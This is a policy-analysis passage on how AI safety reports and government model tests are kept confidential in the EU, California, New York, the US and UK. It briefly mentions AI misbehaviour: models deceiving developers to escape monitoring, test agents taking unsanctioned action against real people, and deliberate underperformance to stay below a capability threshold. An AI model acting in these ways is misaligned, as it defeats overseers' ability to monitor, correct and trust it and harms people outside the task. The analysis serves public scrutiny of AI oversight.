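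Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless a test was designed to provoke this.

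The EU code treats a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in itself, so OpenAI could owe the EU a report on the attack on Hugging Face even though California concluded that the attack did not meet its reporting threshold. Promising to keep a report confidential does not help a regulator if the law does not require the company to file one.

The public cannot request either kind of report, and only staff who need to see the reports on internal use may read them. The office and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

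From January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report does not cover the summaries about internal use, so the public may never learn what they contained, even in aggregate.

The attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to file. SB 53 does not let the emergency services office restrict a model, even if a summary is alarming. Officials could warn the developer, tell other agencies or persuade the attorney general to investigate whether the developer has broken any law.

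### New York's filings from January 2027

In New York, developers will send much the same information to the new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. Large developers must file summaries of their assessments of internal use, and incident reports are due within 72 hours, much sooner than in California. The office will publish a yearly report.

| | European Union | California | New York from January 2027 |
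|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Main regular filing | Full Model Report for each model, from companies that sign the code | Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Same as California |
| When it is due | By release, with updates | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same as California |
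| Usual limit for incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What the public receives | A company summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | A yearly anonymised report on incidents | A yearly report |
| Recipient's power to restrict a model | Yes, through the Commission | No | No |

New York's office could use its rulemaking power to ask for fuller reports, but it may struggle to use confidential filings to justify a new rule in public.

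### What secrecy costs outsiders and later rules

How much a confidential report improves enforcement depends on the recipient's powers. The AI Office can test M, and the Commission can restrict it. An equally candid report to California would give officials little more than advance warning.

Officials also need the staff to question what they receive. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes, The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, a Model Report is mostly a longer system card that fewer people can read.

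Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the AI Office is doing this work well, and the Commission has said little even about basic facts. According to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a spokesperson said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", but the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. Naming those versions would not reveal how to build a weapon.

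The European Ombudsman can inspect Commission documents when investigating a complaint, and the Act's scientific panel can obtain information through the Commission. These powers are a real check on the AI Office, but neither body can share confidential details with the researchers and journalists who might spot a mistake.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to write the next rule. New York law requires an agency proposing a regulation to cite and summarise any scientific study, report or analysis that served as its basis. By 2028, New York's office might conclude from two years of filings that models scoring above 80 on the hacking tasks need special safeguards. If those filings were confidential summaries from a few companies, the office would have to either ask the public to trust it or justify the threshold with weaker public evidence. Developers who opposed the rule could then attack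 that evidence while knowing that their own files supported the limit.

California has a similar difficulty. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. The yearly incident report will be of limited help, because it omits the summaries of internal use and the definition of an incident will often exclude events that cause no injury. A legislature needs less evidence to impose a process duty, because it can require companies to assess their models without proving that a model just above a threshold is more dangerous than one just below it.

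Combining the figures helps only a little. If 200 companies filed reports, a state could publish their average score without exposing any of them. But if only half a dozen filed, readers could often guess which company had suffered a particular incident, so officials would have to remove the details that others could learn from.

### Whether confidentiality makes companies candid

Defenders of confidential reporting usually argue that regulators would learn less without it. M's developer might write the AI Office an honest page about the weaknesses in its safeguards, but have its lawyers cut the page to a sentence if competitors, attackers and plaintiffs could read it. It might also stop running tests that could produce embarrassing results.

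Aviation provides the best-known evidence for this. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance to approach Dulles airport and flew into a Virginia mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

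The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began receiving the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since collected more than two million reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can also usually avoid a penalty.

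The number of reports suggests that these protections work, but it does not show whether people report because of confidentiality or because they avoid punishment. A case at American Airlines suggests that avoiding punishment matters more. The company's similar programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 when it and the pilots' union could not agree on protection from discipline, and keeping the reports from the public was not the main issue.

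AI incident reporting adopts the confidentiality of earlier reporting systems but few of their other protections. The EU's AI Office both receives incident reports and investigates the companies that send them. Under its code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but OpenAI could still face a fine over facts it disclosed itself. California's Office of Emergency Services can pass incident reports to other state agencies.

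Immunity would be harder to justify for AI developers than for pilots. A pilot who reports a mistake has usually also risked their own life, and gains little from repeating it. A company can profit from releasing a dangerous model early, so a promise not to punish whatever it disclosed could give it an easy way to avoid penalties for recklessness.

Aviation also shows that companies are not always candid with regulators in private. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, the aircraft involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. Aircraft makers routinely give the FAA proprietary information confidentially, but Boeing still had a commercial reason to mislead the agency, because it wanted to avoid more expensive pilot training.

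The EU's recent experience is more like Boeing's than like that of the pilots reporting to NASA. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Office documents in confidence, and officials still had to use their legal powers to get enough information. Confidentiality probably makes it easier for a company to answer a direct question fully, but the regulator needs to ask the question and be able to punish a false answer.

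NASA's system also publishes far more than California plans to. Anyone can search a database of reports, with the names removed, and read how a crew misheard an instruction or entered the wrong altitude. The system protects the person who made the mistake but makes the mistake public, which is what TWA's pilots needed in 1974. There are too few AI developers for them to stay anonymous as hundreds of thousands of pilots can, but their employees may be able to. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler. A separate body without enforcement powers could collect accounts from engineers at several companies and publish the lessons once the weaknesses were fixed.

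## Pre-deployment testing agreements with government institutes

A regulator that receives a confidential report has to decide whether to believe it. CAISI in the United States and AISI in the UK partly avoid this problem by running their own tests, often before a model is released. Neither has a legal right to access the models, so both depend on voluntary agreements with developers.

### How an agreement works

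Suppose the developer of model M signs an agreement with CAISI. Before release, it gives CAISI's staff access to a version of M with the safeguards reduced or removed. The staff run their own hacking tasks, sometimes with experts from other agencies, and may do the most sensitive work on classified systems. They tell the developer what they found so it can fix weaknesses before launch, and they may test M again afterwards. The developer has no legal duty to follow their advice.

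The best public description of the agreements' terms is *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a short May 2026 announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. The announcement omits most of the terms that determine what outsiders can learn.

| Subject | What NIST disclosed | What it left out |
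|---|---|---|
| Timing | CAISI can test models before and after release | How long before release it gets them |
| Version tested | Developers "frequently" reduce or remove safeguards | Whether they have to |
| Testers | Experts from across government can take part and give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce | Who may see transcripts, and how long CAISI keeps them |
| Setting | The agreements support classified testing | Which results become classified |
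| Results | The agreements support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements | Whether a developer can review or veto a public report |
| Withdrawal | Nothing | How either side can end the agreement |

A developer's veto over publication would matter most. If M's developer has one, CAISI could learn that M solves 83 of the 100 tasks and be unable to disclose it. If the developer can only comment on a draft, the government decides whether to disclose the result. NIST's description of the agreements fits either arrangement.

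### From two companies to five

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The Trump administration kept them but changed the terms. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that both partnerships "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding). NIST said the new terms followed directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

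Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined CAISI's pre-deployment testing agreements on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST did not list the models or give any results, so the figure shows little beyond the amount of testing.

The 2026 agreements focus more on national security and on competition with other countries. This makes publication harder, because officials must declassify the results of a classified test before they can be published, even if the developer agrees to publication.

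### How CAISI's public reports stopped

The announcement soon disappeared, though the testing continued. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported on 11 May that the link to it led to an error page and later to CAISI's own site. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately explain the removal.

In June, White House officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 9 June, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The pause was to last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409, which created a separate, classified process for measuring models' cyber ability. Officials were also increasingly worried that models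 such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

That worry does not justify withholding whole reports, and UK AISI has published a hacking score for Mythos itself. A short pause while officials decided what to classify would be easier to defend. Bureaucratic rivalry may also have contributed, since some officials thought the order assigned work that CAISI was already doing to a new group. Developers do not seem to have asked for the pause, and OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI only a week earlier.

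The harm done by this silence became clear the same month, when the government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch. According to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, Anthropic replied that rival models could do the same things and that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that these tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among people close to the president. A public report comparing Fable 5 with its rivals on the same tasks could have done much to settle the dispute.

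Two members of Congress objected to the halt. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science office on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepts that the National Security Agency should have a role and that foreign theft is a real risk, but asks the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argues that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings and that its reports on Chinese models help American businesses avoid unsafe ones.

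In a letter on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for the specific reasons for removing the documents about the agreements and blocking the reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked why CAISI had lost two leaders in four months. Collin Burns left in April after four days, and Chris Fall left in July after three months.

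Khanna also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which it was supposed to study under the AI Action Plan. The danger of misuse can hardly explain this omission.

### What CAISI has published since

The pause was only partial, since CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that Moonshot AI had released a week earlier and was about to offer for download.

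The testers used ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws that OpenAI later used on Astra. K3 scored 32% and never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so success there would not guarantee success against a real company.

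The assessment shows that CAISI can discuss Moonshot's model more freely than American ones. The two institutes did not need Moonshot's permission to describe a model that was already on the market. They tested American models with some safeguards switched off, which would have required the developers' help, and they describe those models only as a group. A legislator can therefore learn roughly how capable the best American models were in July but not which companies made them.

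CAISI had also published evaluations of Chinese models before the pause, including one of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. But in late 2024 the two institutes had also issued joint reports on named American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI does not appear to have published anything similar since June 2026.

The centre has continued to work openly on test methods. By October it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November it asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know.

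A partner company has also published results. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed under a research agreement with the centre. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and the questions concern processes that could make either useful or harmful substances. Scale tested about 30 models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. Scale announced the results but keeps the test data private, much as ISED recommends.

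### What UK AISI publishes and how it gets access

UK AISI is a directorate of Britain's science and technology department. According to Transformer, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times as many staff. It also publishes much more than CAISI about named American models. In one 2026 evaluation, reported by Digital Today, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the institute's hardest hacking tasks and Mythos solved 68.6%. GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in two of ten attempts. No model completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems.

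Other results come out later and in combined form. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of trends across two years of testing. In July 2026, UK AISI used internal tests from the previous year to measure how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones in hacking. The lag fell from six to ten months through most of 2025 to four to seven months by mid-2026. These figures help anyone writing a rule estimate how long a restriction on closed models would be effective before a downloadable model had the same capability.

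UK AISI withholds most of what it learns about specific weaknesses. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. Outsiders learn about individual ones mainly when a developer chooses to mention them. Transformer notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that CAISI found. Leaving disclosure to the developer makes sense until it has fixed a weakness, but after that it mostly lets the developer control how the weakness is presented to the public.

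UK AISI has been willing to publish an embarrassing report on one of its own cyber tests, in which AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations.

A journalist could try to get more under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000. Section 41 exempts information that a public body obtained from someone else if releasing it would be a breach of confidence. This exemption would probably cover the records M's developer handed over, but it less clearly covers a score the institute produced itself. Officials could still withhold the score on commercial or national security grounds, but in most such cases they would have to weigh the public interest.

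UK AISI's access to new models depends on goodwill and can be interrupted. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The administration reversed its request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access.

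This happened because another government requested it, not because UK AISI had published something a company disliked. The request did not need the force of law because the developers had no duty to share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted, and suggest that it do more to support Britain's private testing firms.

UK AISI has not asked for compulsory powers. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". It hopes instead to develop good practice with the industry, which could later inform formal technical standards.

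### What voluntary tests can support

An institute that needs a developer's consent has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. If it released M's score of 83 against the developer's wishes, it might not get access to the next model. This effect is hard to measure because it would mostly consist of reports that nobody wrote. There seems to be no public case of a developer cutting off either institute over a critical report. Developers also have good reasons to keep participating, since they get skilled testing for free and a refusal attracts press coverage.

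Developers would have less reason to volunteer for testing if the results had legal consequences. M's developer may welcome news of a leaky filter, which it can repair before launch, but it would be less willing to take a test that might put M above a legal limit of 80 tasks and stop the launch. A legislature that tied a capability threshold to voluntary tests would therefore give the developers closest to the threshold the strongest reason to stop volunteering.

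If test results are confidential, federal officials would also have difficulty justifying a rule publicly, as New York's new office does. CAISI cannot make rules, so another agency would have to rely on its findings and defend them. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court held that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows.

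An agency could partly get around this by testing models that anyone can download. If such models are four to seven months behind, officials could use confidential tests to find the capability level at which models become dangerous, wait for a downloadable model to reach that level, and publish the evidence from that model. The Kimi K3 assessment comes close to this approach. But officials could give a public justification only once the capability was already widely available.

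Supporters of voluntary testing can fairly argue that the alternative was usually no testing. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed their testing agreements in 2024, no law in the United States, Britain or the EU gave a government a usable power to examine a model before release. California's officials still lack that power, and the European Commission has apparently not used its own. CAISI and UK AISI have tested unreleased models with reduced safeguards, which produces evidence that developers can leave out of filings such as California's summaries.

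This reply is convincing about what officials know, but less so about what they can require. In a letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups argued that voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for compulsory, independent and transparent audits. The Fable 5 case also suggests that good evidence may have little effect when the officials making a decision have no duty to consult it.

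### Bills in Congress

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (House Science Committee, 2026), the bill that progressed most smoothly, would make CAISI permanent but leave its testing voluntary. The committee approved it 29-0 in June 2026. Roll Call (2026) reported that members put off changes to the centre's funding. The bill's text, dated 16 June, authorises $20 million a year, compared with the roughly $15 million that Transformer says CAISI has in 2026.

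The bill would give developers broad confidentiality protections. CAISI's director "may" publish an evaluation but would not have to. Information that a developer provides for the centre's work would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and CAISI could make it public only with the developer's consent. No federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities.

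If M's developer gave CAISI a company test report with the score of 83, the bill would stop California from using that report against the company. California could still demand information under its own laws, because the bill doesn't change existing reporting duties. The bill is less clear about a score that CAISI obtained by running its own tasks, since the developer would have provided M but not the score. On a narrow reading, CAISI could publish the score, while on a broad one it would need consent to publish almost anything it learned. Congress could clarify this by adding one sentence to the bill.

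The ban on regulatory use would remove developers' main reason to avoid testing, but it would also make it very hard to turn the results into a rule. Another provision, more helpful to public rule-making, would require CAISI to publish within 180 days a definition of a "covered frontier system" that identifies the capabilities such a system has. This capability threshold would be public, unlike the classified one under Executive Order 14409. But it would mainly determine which systems the voluntary agreements covered, and the bill gives the centre no regulatory or enforcement power.

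Other proposals would make some form of testing compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models before they go on sale (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Their bill uses a compute threshold to decide which developers must take part, so the government could demand to test a model without first knowing its abilities. In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

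*Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan (2026), would write CAISI into law. Transformer reports that the draft would authorise $100 million for the centre and have it license private auditors. Developers would have to hire one but would not have to follow its recommendations. The two representatives introduced the audit provisions separately in July as the FRONTIER Act. That bill would also require large developers to provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

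By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger measure. Their draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). If little of that proof became public, the deal could replace documents that anyone can read under California's law with better ones that only the secretary sees. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which include a federal testing role (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

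None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Under compulsory testing, M's developer could no longer refuse access. That would not by itself bring back public reports, because the order to stop publishing them came from the White House. If Congress wanted the public to see test results, it would have to require CAISI to publish them.

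## The classified capability threshold in the 2026 US executive order

Before the AI Security and Innovation Act proposed a public threshold, the White House had chosen a classified one. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, calls for a classified test of models' hacking ability. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks to examine it before release. The order is public, but officials decide who can know the qualifying score.

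### Section 3 step by step

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three departments 60 days to build the test and a voluntary framework for using it: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency). They had to consult the Commerce Department but did not have to follow its advice.

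Section 3(a) requires the departments to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes covered. The process assesses only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers would fall below the threshold. The order calls the process classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is classified too and that officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

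The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to deciding whether a particular model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both.

Suppose the developer of model M takes part in the voluntary framework described in Section 3(b). It asks the government whether M is covered. The NSA tests M on its own hacking tasks, and M scores above the classified threshold. The developer then gives the government access to M for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and works with officials to choose those partners. They might include banks or power companies that could use M to find and repair flaws in their own systems. The 30 days come before the partners get M, so the public release could be much later. An earlier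 plan would have allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq.

This procedure partly solves the problem of complying with an unknown threshold, because M's developer can ask whether M meets it. But the developer can't ask until it has a model to submit, and a "yes" could delay a planned launch.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves the details to the framework and does not specify whether a developer may publish what the government found. If the terms forbid publication, SB 53's exception for conflicting federal contracts might keep the NSA's result out of M's transparency report.

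Finally, section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". M's developer can therefore refuse the review and release M without breaking the order. But if it takes part and the NSA makes a mistake, it has no protection, because section 5(c) gives no one an enforceable right against the government.

The ban on licensing limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later, when it ordered the restrictions that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and the department relied on an export-control power that it had never used to control access to an AI model. Mythos 5 returned first to trusted partners whom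 the government did not name, and the department lifted all the controls on 30 June.

### A framework that companies could read but not copy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the White House's voluntary framework. On 4 August officials presented the final text to a larger group of companies but would not let them scan or photograph it, according to a September Axios article, *Scoop* (2026). Participants therefore have to work largely from memory.

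The order neither classifies the framework nor requires anyone to publish it, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* points out. An official told Axios in August that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' first *Scoop* (2026) on the framework's contents, from 4 August, reports that it covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. Even some people at the briefings apparently did not know where the threshold was, and a participant quoted in September summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

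It is unclear how this loose definition fits with the NSA's threshold. The classified test may settle the cases that the framework leaves open, and if so, the companies lack the part that matters most. Or officials may have kept some freedom to call a model covered regardless of its score. M's developer would need to know which is true to predict how the government will treat its next model.

The framework also restricts who can use a model during the review. The model must stay in a high-security environment that logs everyone who accesses it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, notes that even the developer's own staff seem to face limits. Such limits could reduce the risks of using an unreleased model inside a company, which most release rules do not cover. But officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, so a developer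 might already have used M internally for months.

The framework does not cover models that anyone can download, which include many of the Chinese models that worry Washington most. On UK AISI's estimates, a downloadable model might match M within months. A review can still give defenders time to repair their systems, but it cannot keep the capability scarce for long.

### The records suit

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The Office of the National Cyber Director said it needed more than 20 days because of limited resources. On 1 September the group sued that office, the White House science office, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, as Allen (2026) recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules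 for AI model release*.

Protect Democracy asked for a quick court order because the records would soon be out of date. New models come out every few weeks, and the group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that each review of a model applies rules that nobody outside can examine in time.

The government released 132 pages in September with nearly everything redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that Michael Kratsios, the head of the science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

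Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October, the government said it had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and refused to release any part of them. The Information reported the refusal, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list that came with the refusal letter.

| Record | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
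| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a model, dated 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Officials were approving partners for early access five weeks before they finished the framework, so they made those decisions without final rules.

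Exemption 1 protects information that the government has properly classified. Officials claim in the letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which is hard to reconcile with the August remark that the framework was unclassified. They may have classified it later, which is lawful even after someone has requested the document, although a senior official must then be personally involved. Or the framework may contain some classified details, in which case the government would normally have to release the rest. The officials claim that no part can be separated. A judge could check this claim by reading the seven pages in private, which the Freedom of Information Act allows.

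Exemption 3 applies when another law requires secrecy, and the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, so it seems an odd basis for withholding a policy that the government wrote. Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, is a more convincing basis for withholding the list of partners, which officials say they derived from customer lists that companies submitted in confidence.

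Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. The draft order is an obvious candidate for this protection. The finished framework is a weaker one, because courts have long refused to let agencies use the protection for deliberations to withhold their "working law", the rules they actually apply, and because the government showed the framework to the companies it concerns. Neither point would defeat a valid claim under Exemption 1, so the case may depend on whether and how officials classified the framework. No court appears to have ruled on any of the exemptions by early December 2026.

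### The reasons for secrecy and the critics' replies

The order does not explain why the test is classified, but there are two plausible arguments for secrecy. A published test could guide adversaries, because the NSA's choice of tasks would show foreign intelligence services which attacks the agency fears and which defences it doubts. Developers could also game a published threshold. If M's developer knew that the line was 80 of 100 known tasks, it could train M to fail four of the 83 it can solve, release it as a model that is not covered, and restore the ability later.

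Both arguments justify hiding the tasks, but they are much weaker reasons to hide what the threshold means. If officials announced that a model is covered once it can take over a well-defended company network without human help, a foreign laboratory would learn almost nothing useful. Gaming is also harder when the pass mark is public but the tasks are not, because M's developer would have to guess which four answers to spoil. Secrecy from the public also does not stop gaming by a developer that officials have briefed.

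Londoño makes a similar distinction for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026). He accepts that officials should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. He thinks outside evaluations are mainly meant to let people trust a developer's safety claims, which a hidden evaluation cannot do. People may suspect that M passed because its developer has friends in the White House, or failed because it has enemies there.

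This review has a narrower purpose than Londoño assumes, though. The order is mainly meant to protect computer systems, and a secret test can help with that even if nobody trusts it. If the NSA finds that M can break into a common type of server, it can warn the server's maker before M goes on sale. Londoño's objection is stronger when officials or companies use the review as evidence that a model is safe for everyone else.

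The AI Now Institute, a research group that usually wants far more regulation than Cato does, also objects to the secrecy. In remarks the institute reposted, Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow there, points out that the public cannot judge the "quality or the relevance" of the benchmarks. Relevance may be the bigger worry. The NSA is probably good at writing hacking tasks, but outsiders cannot tell whether those tasks resemble the attacks that hospitals and small businesses face.

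The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, is more sympathetic to the order's aims. It mainly objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It proposes independent assessors and wants the Commerce Department's standards institute to publish criteria for trusted partners. The second proposal would be easy to adopt because requiring partners to operate critical infrastructure and keep the model secure, for example, reveals nothing about the threshold.

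Many regulators both write and apply a standard, but they normally have to publish a draft, answer comments and defend the result in court. The order requires none of this. An error in the NSA's test, such as a faulty task that makes every model look weaker than it is, could therefore last until someone inside the government noticed it.

Nolan reports that smaller developers object because they expect customers to prefer "government-approved" models, which would help the large companies that attended the briefings. Some developers of downloadable models are not sure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to.

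### Whether a secret threshold can be compulsory

The order's review is formally voluntary, but a company may find it hard to refuse. A source told Axios that developers cooperate partly to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). After what happened to Anthropic in June, M's developer would have good reason to worry about refusing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another think tank that favours light regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" in a comment Nolan quotes.

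That is pressure rather than law, but a secret threshold could also be legally binding. A government cannot fairly punish a company for crossing a limit the company could not see, but officials can disclose the limit to that company alone. American law generally requires agencies to publish their rules, but it protects a person from an unpublished rule only if they lacked "actual and timely notice" of its terms. If the NSA told M's developer that the limit was 80, the limit would not be unenforceable merely because the public had never heard of it.

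An executive order cannot create fines for private companies, so Congress would also have to pass a law for the government to enforce. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace the voluntary arrangement with a compulsory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The bill does not appear to have become law.

Nuclear power regulation is an existing example of a partly secret rule that binds companies. Commercial reactors in the United States need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and every licensed plant must be able to stop the attackers described in the "design basis threat". The public regulation describes well-trained people who are willing to die, may have help from an insider, and may use automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. Only protected documents give the number of attackers and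 the size of the bombs, because an attacker who knew these details could bring one more person or a larger bomb.

Plants must still comply with the protected details. Employees who need the details can see them after a background check with fingerprinting, though some information about the theft of weapons-grade material requires a security clearance. Each plant writes a security plan to match the threat, which the NRC approves and makes a condition of the licence. At least once every three years, the NRC supervises a mock attack on each plant by a trained team. A plant that performs badly has to correct the weakness, and the NRC can fine it or suspend its licence.

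Outsiders can challenge the public part of the rule. The NRC took comments before adopting the current wording in 2007. Public Citizen, a consumer group, and others then sued because the rule left out attacks from the air, an omission they could see and argue about without the secret details. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit upheld the rule, accepting the NRC's view that other parts of the government were responsible for stopping such attacks.

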